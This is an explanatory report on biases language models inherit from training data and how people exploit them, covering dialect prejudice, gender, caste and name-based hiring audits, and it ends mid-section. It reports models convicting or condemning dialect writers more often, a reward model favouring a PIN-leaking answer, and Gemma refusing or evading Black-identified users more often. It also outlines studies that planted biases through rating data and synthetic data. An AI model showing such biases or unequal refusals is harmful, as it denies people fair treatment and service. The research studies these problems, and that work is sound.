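# Biases that general-purpose AI models inherit from training data, and how users exploit them

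## How training data biases a model, and what it means to exploit that

General-purpose AI models, which researchers also call foundation models, learn from very large collections of text, images or other data, and people can use them for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are examples. People made most of the data these models learn from, so it contains their associations, such as which jobs go with which sex or which ways of speaking sound educated. When such a pattern in the training data produces a systematic tendency in a model's outputs, the model has an inherited bias.

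Exploiting a model's bias means deliberately using it to get a biased result. Most research treats inherited bias as an accident to measure and reduce, but some people want that result. A job applicant may gain from a screening model that scores certain writing styles above others, and an employer who wants fewer applicants from one group may welcome a model that scores that group lower.

A model may give a biased answer because its training data contained the bias, because later training added or shifted it, because the company wrote it into the model's instructions, or because the user asked for it. The remedy and the people responsible depend on the cause, so it helps to follow one bias from the start. African American English is a good example because researchers have measured its treatment at several stages. Linguists describe it as a rule-governed variety of English used by many but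 not all Black Americans, and by some other people. Its grammar allows "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually, and "he at home" without a verb.

### Collecting and filtering the text

Training corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a well-known corpus built from it, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). They estimated that 51.3% of its pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States did. They acknowledge that server location is a rough guide to where an author lives. They also found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model that had to choose between the two groups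 showed the same bias. The gap was narrower in the corpus's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles, so a corpus's mix of sources affects its bias.

Raw web text is full of spam and fragments, so developers discard most of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual filtering tools, which include simple rules and classifiers that score each document. One method discards documents to which a much smaller language model assigns very low probability, and a newer one uses an existing model to grade each document against a written definition of quality. All of these methods need some standard of good text. If that standard comes from mainstream English, text in a dialect will tend to score badly whatever its merits.

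C4 was filtered with the crudest tool, a list of banned words. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and of text about LGBTQ people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later ran a dialect detector over 12 open collections, including C4 with and without the list. The detector labelled 447,032 documents as African American English in the version without the list and 280,604 in the version with it. The list therefore removed about 37% of these documents, compared with roughly 8% of all documents.

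The remaining African American English text made up 0.07% of C4, 0.007% of RedPajama, and 0.18% of RedPajama's lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. About one in eight US residents is Black. The comparison is imperfect because many people who speak African American English write their web pages in mainstream English, but that can't reasonably explain a gap this large.

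Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters on equal samples of text that the detector had labelled, with high confidence, as African American English or as white mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the text labelled African American English. This result deserves some caution because the detector may have mislabelled some of the text. It learned from Twitter posts, and when three speakers of African American English checked its work on C4, they found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the documents it was barely sure about and in 23% of those it was surest about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, some of what the filters removed was junk that a good filter should remove, and the real share of the dialect in these collections would be even smaller than the published figures.

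The text that does represent the dialect is often poor in quality. The checkers judged that 51% of the C4 documents in which they found the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts that had borrowed the style to sell things, and at least a tenth of the detected documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The checkers thought that about a quarter of the surviving texts reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly agreed about which ones. More data of this sort would not obviously help. The banned-word list did remove many offensive texts, as its makers intended. Filters were less likely to remove transcripts of ordinary speech than lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

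Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are separate models that check what goes into or comes out of a finished system, on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, caught 38.1% and 21.5% respectively. In a sample of 500 sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed.

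The same audit found that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans. The list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of them, which suggests that many came from pornographic pages. In that case, the web's portrayal of the group is part of the problem, and keeping the sentences also has a drawback.

### Pretraining, then training on human judgments

In pretraining, the first stage of training proper, the model learns to predict each next word or piece of a word in the filtered text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its probabilities match that text. Nothing in this process labels which patterns are facts about the language and which are prejudices of the writers.

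Measuring how closely a model follows its training data requires access to both, and most companies publish neither. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined OLMo, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its training text. The researchers counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as each of 220 occupations in that text. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the model write about the same occupations more than three million times in total. The pretrained model's output tracked the data but gave women a slightly smaller share. Researchers use the term bias amplification when a model's output is more lopsided than its data.

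Post-training follows pretraining and turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then, in the most common method, human raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model is wrong more often about one kind of English, the main model gets worse guidance on how to respond to people who write it.

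Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, checked this with a paired test, which changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest the same. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. Seventeen reward models then picked the better answer in both versions. On average, they were 4 percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, where a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but the answer that gave away the PIN higher in the rewritten version.

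It is unclear how much of this comes from the dialect and how much from clumsy rewriting. Dialect speakers who had rated one part of the rewriting software thought it preserved meaning well but gave it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions of answers above the rewritten ones, but when Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 tended to score the dialect text higher. That second test was also flawed, because the texts were not answers and the models had to score them without a prompt. The drop in accuracy is probably real, but the evidence that reward models penalize the dialect itself is weaker.

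Deas and colleagues also found that reward models steer replies toward mainstream English even when the user writes in African American English. Whether this is harmful is debatable. They cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Many speakers may want a system that understands the dialect without imitating it.

Companies expect post-training to reduce bias, and on some measures it does. In Thaler's experiment, the post-trained versions of OLMo gave women a larger share than the pretrained version had, though the same occupations stayed male. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the exercise on the newer OLMo 3 after each training stage. They asked for short life stories of people in 15 occupations without stating the person's sex, then used a classifier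 to identify it in the 9,600 stories. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as in the pretrained model after the first post-training stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. An occupation that started at an even split would therefore be 70% women after the first stage, 73% after the second and 76% after the third.

The ranking of occupations hardly changed. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women and carpenters the least likely, by an enormous margin. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the model's stories contained more women than the US workforce does. This was already true of the pretrained OLMo 3, whereas the older OLMo had leaned toward men. The two teams used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but you clearly cannot infer which way a model leans from the fact that it learned from the web. Gadhia and colleagues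 also could not find the cause of the later shift in the data for the first post-training stage, where female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of the chosen occupations were mostly male.

Post-training can also hide a bias. Bias is overt when a model responds to a group's name, and covert when it responds to cues that only imply the group, such as dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) argues that post-training may suppress a model's response to explicit labels but not to linguistic cues. That would fit the experiments on covert stereotypes, in which models described Black people favorably when the group was named but judged speakers of African American English harshly.

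### How probabilities become words

After training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word at each position in a sentence. The method used to choose a word from these probabilities can add its own bias.

Suppose that 60% of the doctors in the training text are "he" and 40% are "she", and that the model has learned these proportions perfectly. If the system always picks the most likely word, it will write "he" every time a user asks for a story about a doctor. The 60–40 split in the data becomes 100–0 in the output, even though the model's probabilities were exactly right.

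Most chatbots do not always take the likeliest word. They draw at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leader. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

| Temperature *T* | Chance of "he" | Chance of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
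| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At ordinary settings, the effect is modest. This may be why Thaler and colleagues, who tested no temperature below 0.7, saw little change in the pretrained model when they varied the method of choosing words. Most of the amplification they measured must have another source. Raising the temperature weakens a lean toward either gender, and a present-day model may well write "she" for the doctor. In the experiment on OLMo 3, raising the temperature lowered the odds of a female character, as one would expect of a model that already leans toward women.

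The company's standing instructions and the user's request also affect the answer at this point. They can change it a lot, but they do not remove the biases the model learned in training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested whether asking a model to reason step by step would reduce bias. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, it reduced the measured bias, but the pattern across occupations still matched the pretrained model's almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

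### What a group looks like, and what its members get

Researchers distinguish representational harm from allocative harm. Representational harm concerns how a model portrays a group. A model causes it when it makes every nurse a woman, or when it has learned African American English mainly from song lyrics and advertisements. Allocative harm concerns what members of the group receive, such as a job interview, a loan or a service that works. A reward model that is less accurate on a dialect contributes to allocative harm, because people who write in that dialect may end up with a worse assistant. Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. The association behind a stereotype in a story, where no particular person loses anything, may keep someone from getting a job when it is part of a hiring tool.

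US discrimination law deals mostly with allocation and has two main theories. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An employer who instructs a screening model to mark down women commits disparate treatment, and the employer's intent is central to the claim.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Nobody has to intend the harm, so an employer may be liable for relying on a model whose bias nobody had noticed.

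A common first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a model passes 100 of the men and 70 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in this example would reach 0.80 if the model passed 80 women instead of 70.

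The guideline is only a rule of thumb. If 20 men and 20 women had applied, and 10 men and 7 women had passed, the ratio would again be 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. It also takes other evidence to find the cause of the gap, because the model may have learned a stereotype, or the two groups may differ in some qualification that the job really requires.

### Ways of exploiting a bias

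The crudest way to exploit a model's biases is to get it to produce hostile content. Web text contains a lot of abuse aimed at particular groups, and a model trained on it can produce more. Post-training teaches the model to refuse, but the associations remain, and a user can still elicit them by finding the right wording or a product with weak restrictions. The user wants the insult itself, and the harm is representational, at least at first.

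Other people adapt to a model's preferences for gain, and need not bear anyone ill will. If a model scores certain features of a text highly for no good reason, writers can benefit from including them. The best-studied case is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by people or other models. This matters when a model screens résumés, because applicants who know about the preference, or who happen to use the same model, move up at the expense of those who don't.

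A third way to exploit a model's bias is to use it as cover for intended discrimination. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, calls hiding discrimination behind a seemingly neutral data process "masking". It observes that any bias that can enter such a process by accident can also be introduced on purpose. An employer who wants to avoid Black applicants and knows that a certain model marks down their dialect can buy that model and cite its scores. Legally, this is clearly disparate treatment, but it is hard to prove because an employer who exploits the bias and one who never noticed it have the same software and get the same list of candidates. The decision-makers' written records then become important, as they did after US officials used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cancel.

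All of these start from a bias that already exists. People can also plant a bias in data that others will train on, and two studies from 2026 suggest that this is easier than one would hope.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examined training on human ratings, in which a rater marks which of two answers is better but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to carry some bias, raters who care only about quality will reward the bias too. The paper first tested such a model with a harmless bias, the needless use of a particular keyword. Training raised the share of its answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. The paper then tested nine other biases, including sexism, populism and the promotion of named brands, using a milder method in which a reward model picks the best of several answers, and all nine grew. Breaking the link between quality and bias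 stopped the growth, which is good evidence that the link caused it. Existing defences did not solve the problem without making the answers worse.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, showed that synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, can pass on a chosen social bias even when no single item in it looks objectionable. Their test asked questions that the given facts could not settle, so the right answer was always "unknown", and scored how often the model named the stereotyped group instead. After training on the biased data, average bias scores rose by 25.2 points in a Llama model, 19.5 in a Mistral model and 16.4 in an OLMo model, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The largest rise, 46.3 points, was for the stereotype of Muslims as dangerous. Synthetic computer code also passed on the bias, though more weakly. These figures are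 the highest points reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. The models kept most of their general ability, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. A statistical screen detected some of the contamination.

In both studies, the researchers planted the biases themselves, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are not evidence that anyone has planted a bias in a real product. But companies do train models on data that other people and other models produce, and a model that picked up a planted bias from that data would look, from outside, just like one that had inherited an ordinary bias.

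### How risk catalogues describe this

Engineers and regulators work from lists of known risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) compiles a long one for general-purpose AI, with the European Union's AI Act in mind. The catalogue is in the public domain so that people writing technical standards can copy from it. It is mainly for providers, who develop a model or system and put it on the market, and to a lesser extent for deployers, who use one in their own work.

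The catalogue's entries on bias cover much of the path described above. One is on unintentional amplification, where a model's outputs are more biased than its data. Another is on systemic bias against particular communities, which the catalogue attributes to a system's design and governance as well as its training data. A third is on homogenization, where many products rely on a few models, so the same people may be unjustifiably rejected everywhere they apply. According to the catalogue, users can also keep showing a bias they picked up from a model after they stop using it. The remedies it lists are rebalancing the data, changing the training and correcting the finished model.

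Entries on exploitation are scattered across other headings. Self-preference appears under model evaluation, and training-data poisoning under model development. The closest entry to masking, under explainability, covers techniques that hide a model's reliance on race or sex so that its explanations cite only acceptable factors. An entry on large-scale manipulation comes closest to describing the deliberate use of bias to cause harm, but it concerns whole populations rather than a single employer using software whose bias suits its purposes.

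Surveys of the field separate bias from misuse in different ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) covers bias at length but only in models used as their developers intended, leaving deliberate misuse to a separate literature. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao et al., 2025) classes both as harms to outsiders that may begin in the training data, but still lists them separately. This separation is awkward for anyone trying to prevent exploitation. A provider's fairness team may know which groups its model marks down but never ask who would pay to use that bias, while its security team looks for attackers and does not count a customer with a lawful subscription as one.

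## Judgments about speakers of African American English

The best-known evidence that language models judge people by their dialect comes from a March 2024 preprint by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. *Nature* published a revised version that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The researchers gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured what the models predicted about the writers. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies still use their method.

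### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have run "matched guise" experiments since 1960. Listeners hear the same passage in two accents or languages and answer questions about the speakers. Any difference in the answers shows what the listeners associate with each way of speaking.

Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to text. They take two texts with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". They put each text into an unfinished sentence about its writer, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and give the two versions to the model separately. They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. Only the wording of the text differs between the two versions, so any difference in the probabilities must come from that wording.

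For *n* pairs of texts, the association between a word *x* and the dialect is:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ *p*(*x* | dialect text) / *p*(*x* | standard text) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect text and 0.1% after the standard one. That pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a negative score means the word is more likely after standard English. Being common in general doesn't raise a word's score, because general frequency cancels out of the ratio. The team averaged the adjective scores over nine unfinished sentences, since small changes in wording can shift a model's predictions.

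The team used the same procedure for occupations. For verdicts, it compared the probabilities of two words, such as "acquitted" and "convicted", and counted the more likely one as the model's decision.

The paired texts were 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. People who write in different dialects tend to write about different things, so the team repeated the tests with 2,000 unpaired tweets, with broadly the same results. They tested 12 versions of five models: four of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

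### Adjectives from 1933

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys in which Americans picked from a list of 84 words the five that best described an ethnic group. Researchers ran the surveys in 1933, 1951 and 1969, and others repeated them in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues used the 37 adjectives that every model could produce as a single unit of text.

| Who or what was describing whom | Five strongest adjectives |
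|---|---|
| Survey participants on African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Survey participants on African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, when the prompt named race | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, when only the dialect differed | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The covert associations matched the oldest survey best. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey and 0.23 against the 2012 one. The 2012 score is not reliably above chance. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 showed the same decline. The team could not run this comparison on GPT-4 because OpenAI disclosed too few of the model's probabilities.

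Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the survey participants knew which group they were describing, while the models completed sentences about an unidentified writer of tweets. It would be fairer to compare the models with people judging the same tweets, who might have been just as harsh. The contrast between GPT-4's two lists is more informative because the same model produced both.

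### Jobs and verdicts

Across 84 occupations, the average association with African American English was −0.046, so writing in the dialect lowered the probability of a typical job by 4% to 5%. The jobs least associated with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment. The association explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

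The prestige result depends on the older models. The *Nature* article reports that the trend held for every model, though less strongly for GPT-3.5. But in the preprint's table, the GPT-3.5 result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the team could not test GPT-4. The results therefore provide little evidence that the commercial chatbots of the time steered dialect speakers toward low-prestige work.

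The verdicts are stronger evidence. In one experiment, the model had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime. In the other, it had to sentence a person who had committed first-degree murder to life or death. In both, the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as the defendant's words.

| Model | Convicted: dialect | Convicted: standard | Death sentence: dialect | Death sentence: standard |
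|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The conviction gap was widest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that people were most likely to use. Among the smaller models, the base versions of RoBERTa and T5 were exceptions, choosing the death penalty more often for standard English. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so the percentages can't be used to predict what a model would do with a real case file. But they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision when it has little other information.

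### Rival explanations

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models mark down every dialect, or any text that looks full of mistakes. They ran these tests only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and measured stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives from 1933 minus the average score of the rest.

On one set of stories, African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006, though the Indian English score could be due to chance. "Finna", an African American English word for "about to", scored 0.070, and its Southern counterpart "fixin to" scored 0.033. The team also garbled standard English tweets by altering about a quarter of the words at random. The garbled tweets scored 0.048 and the genuine African American English tweets 0.097, even though the garbled ones were much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going",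 had no effect.

These tests are good evidence that African American English draws an extra penalty, but they also suggest that part of the effect is not specific to it. Garbling produced half the effect, and in RoBERTa, Indian English scored nearly as high as African American English (0.046 against 0.053).

The tests of single grammatical features are the most convincing because they used short, controlled phrases, whereas the paired tweets do not always differ in dialect alone. For example, one translation turns "finna" into "finally going to", and another replaces a form of the N-word with "a guy". On average, all eight features evoked the stereotypes, with effects ranging from 0.111 for the habitual "be" to 0.013 for a missing verb ending, as in "she sing". Sentences with several features had a stronger effect than sentences with one.

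### What human feedback changed

To see what post-training does, the team compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. They rated how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, from −2 to 2. When the prompt named race, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. (The *Nature* version prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative number.) When only the dialect differed, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

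The gap between overt and covert bias widened because the overt answers improved. The *Nature* article makes the stronger claim that models trained with human feedback show more covert prejudice. Stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but that difference was not significant either. The comparison also covers only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

GPT-3 already had the covert stereotypes, which points to pretraining as their source. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that these stereotypes persist because developers know about overt racism and look for it. Filters and human raters remove much of the overt racism, but the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

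Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked inside the models for a mechanism behind implicit bias. When a text was ambiguous about race, models with post-training were less likely than models without it to represent race in their early layers, the first stages of processing. Safety behaviour that depends on recognizing race therefore probably doesn't start in these cases. Steering the models to represent race more strongly reduced their implicit bias, which is evidence against trying to cure bias by making models colour-blind.

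### Newer models and other dialects

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The paper reported effect sizes, meaning the average difference between paired scores divided by the spread of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

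When the models rated tweets one at a time, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, but most effects were small to moderate. The effect for articulation was among the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7, while the effect for determination was below 0.2 in all three models and not significant in Llama. When the models received both tweets together, the gaps mostly grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect rose by about half. The gaps did not grow consistently in other versions of Llama.

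The models here rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them. A crowdworker's tidy translation may actually read as more articulate than the original tweet, so some of the gap may have little to do with stereotypes. Determination has less to do with prose style, and the models' ratings of it barely differed between the dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This shrank the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but it did not reliably do so when the model compared them side by side. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better, though the results varied from run to run.

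The bias also appears in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven regional dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in dialect with standard German translations checked by a native speaker, and presented the two versions of each text as the work of different writers. The models then had to assign adjectives to the writers or make decisions about them, such as which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

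All ten models linked writers of German dialects with negative traits and made stereotyped decisions about them. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but in the adjective task the models associated them with unfriendliness. The design probably makes the bias look larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the model sees both texts at once and has to give one writer the worse job. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute dialect bias purely to American racism.

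Both studies also suggest that post-training does not reliably remove overt bias. In the German study, stating that someone writes in a dialect produced more bias than showing the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model in side-by-side comparisons, but when models rated tweets one at a time, the label slightly reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. These results may differ from Hofmann's because Hofmann's prompts named a race rather than a way of speaking, and developers have worked much harder to reduce racial bias. But *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used matched guise probing to study the limits of human-feedback training, found unfavourable adjectives for African Americans in every model it tested, even when the prompt named race, so the pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 evidently does not hold for all models.

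### When the user states a race

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Irti Haq and Belén Saldías examined how a model responds to its own user. They took 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete each in one sentence. They wrote six versions of each request. In three, the user claimed to be a white, Black or Singaporean man. In the other three, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The models produced over 24,000 responses.

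Qwen never refused, so the findings on refusals apply only to Gemma. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were white. Only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were outright blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which still leave the user without an answer and with more work to do.

Of these softer refusals, 630 went to users who said they were Black, a combined 848 to those who said they were white or Singaporean, 116 to those who wrote in African American English, 95 to those who wrote in standard English without stating an identity, and 16 to those who wrote in Singlish. Each group made about 2,200 requests. Stating any race seems to have made Gemma less compliant, with the largest effect for users who said they were Black. Haq and Saldías emphasize that dialect nearly eliminated refusals,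 but this was true only of Singlish, since African American English drew no fewer refusals than standard English.

Requests in dialect also got less sanitized answers. An automated classifier rated answers to users who stated no identity as slightly more negative, by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, about a former US congressman, users who said they were Black or Singaporean got vague references to legal trouble, while answers to the dialect versions gave his conviction and prison term. Many people would prefer the blunter answer, but the treatment is unfair because a user's self-description or way of writing determines how candid an answer is, without the user knowing it.

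Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect text with the help of a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, without involving native speakers. The dialect appeared only in a short instruction before each sentence. The study therefore shows how two models respond to a few conspicuous markers, and its results may not hold for people who speak these dialects.

### Caste

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that bias research has concentrated on race, gender and other identities that matter most in richer countries. Caste, the hereditary ranking of South Asian society, is a natural comparison with dialect because a model can infer it from a surname without anyone mentioning it.

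The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) tested Grok, Gemini and Claude with the same prompts. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a laboratory, all three gave surnames associated with dominant castes. None gave a surname associated with Dalits, the group the caste system has historically oppressed most severely. For a person who cleans out human waste by hand, a practice India has outlawed, Grok gave a surname tied to the communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude gave names that the audit did not link to those communities.

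The models also differed when they polished professional biographies. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" from two people's descriptions of themselves, Claude sometimes kept it, and Grok usually kept it. Someone who uses the word as a political identity may not want an editor to remove it.

This audit, by an advocacy group, was small and gives no counts for its results. One comparison, between two imaginary entrepreneurs, changed both the first name and the surname, so it did not isolate the effect of the surname. Other work points the same way. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports a strong skew toward dominant castes in DeepSeek-V3, and an *MIT Technology Review* investigation excerpted by The Living Library found caste bias in GPT-5 and in Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

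The dialect experiments have mostly used small open models or older commercial ones, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do on the same tests.

### Screening people by how they write

An employer who wanted to use a model's dialect bias to mask discrimination would need writing that shows the dialect. Formal applications would show little of it, because many dialect speakers write them in standard English. Social-media posts are a more serious risk, and Hofmann and colleagues note that automated analysis of applicants' posts is already in use.

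A side experiment, in which the models classified the writers of tweets as having a high or low IQ, gives a rough idea of the possible harm. GPT-4 chose "high" for 5.5% of the tweets in African American English and 17.0% of those in standard English. If an employer had used that answer as a filter, the impact ratio would have been 0.32, far below the four-fifths guideline. For GPT-3.5, the shares were 63.3% and 83.9%, and the ratio was 0.75. A sensible employer wouldn't screen people this way, but a vaguer question about "communication skills" might elicit the same associations and attract much less attention.

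Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison enlarges the bias, so a tool that ranks applicants against one another may disadvantage speakers of African American English more than one that scores each person separately. Surnames could be a similar proxy for caste in hiring or in matchmaking, where *Sima AIunty* (2026) audits models for caste bias.

Hofmann and colleagues describe no case of anyone doing this deliberately. They worry mainly about employers and courts that would use a biased model without knowing it. The later dialect studies are also experiments, so they show that someone could exploit the bias deliberately, but not how often anyone does. An outside auditor could check a particular tool by running the same posts through it in both dialects. An organization that saw a gap in the results and kept using the tool could not easily claim ignorance, though the gap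 alone would not prove intent.

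## Audits of hiring recommendations that change only the name

Nearly all job applications carry a name, and many American names suggest a person's sex and race. Economists have long used names to test employers for bias. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than résumés with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a callback gap of about two percentage points in a similar experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

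Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, and they disagree about which groups the models favour.

### How the test works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the economists' design to 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. They showed each model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen.

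Only the pairs that got different answers matter for the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *n* the number of all pairs, then:

gap in percentage points = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

For GPT-3.5, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *n* was 24,024, so the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), which is about 186 here. Values above 6.6 are significant at the 1% level.

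Only the name differs within each pair, so it must have caused a gap this large. The test can't show what about the name mattered. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that names also convey education, income and citizenship, so a penalty for "Jamal" may be partly a penalty for seeming poor. The test also doesn't predict the impact ratio in a real company, where applicants differ in more than their names and the screening software adds its own criteria.

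An average gap of zero between white and Black names doesn't mean that names have no effect on individual decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of pairs, but it favoured the white name in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out.

### From white names to women's names

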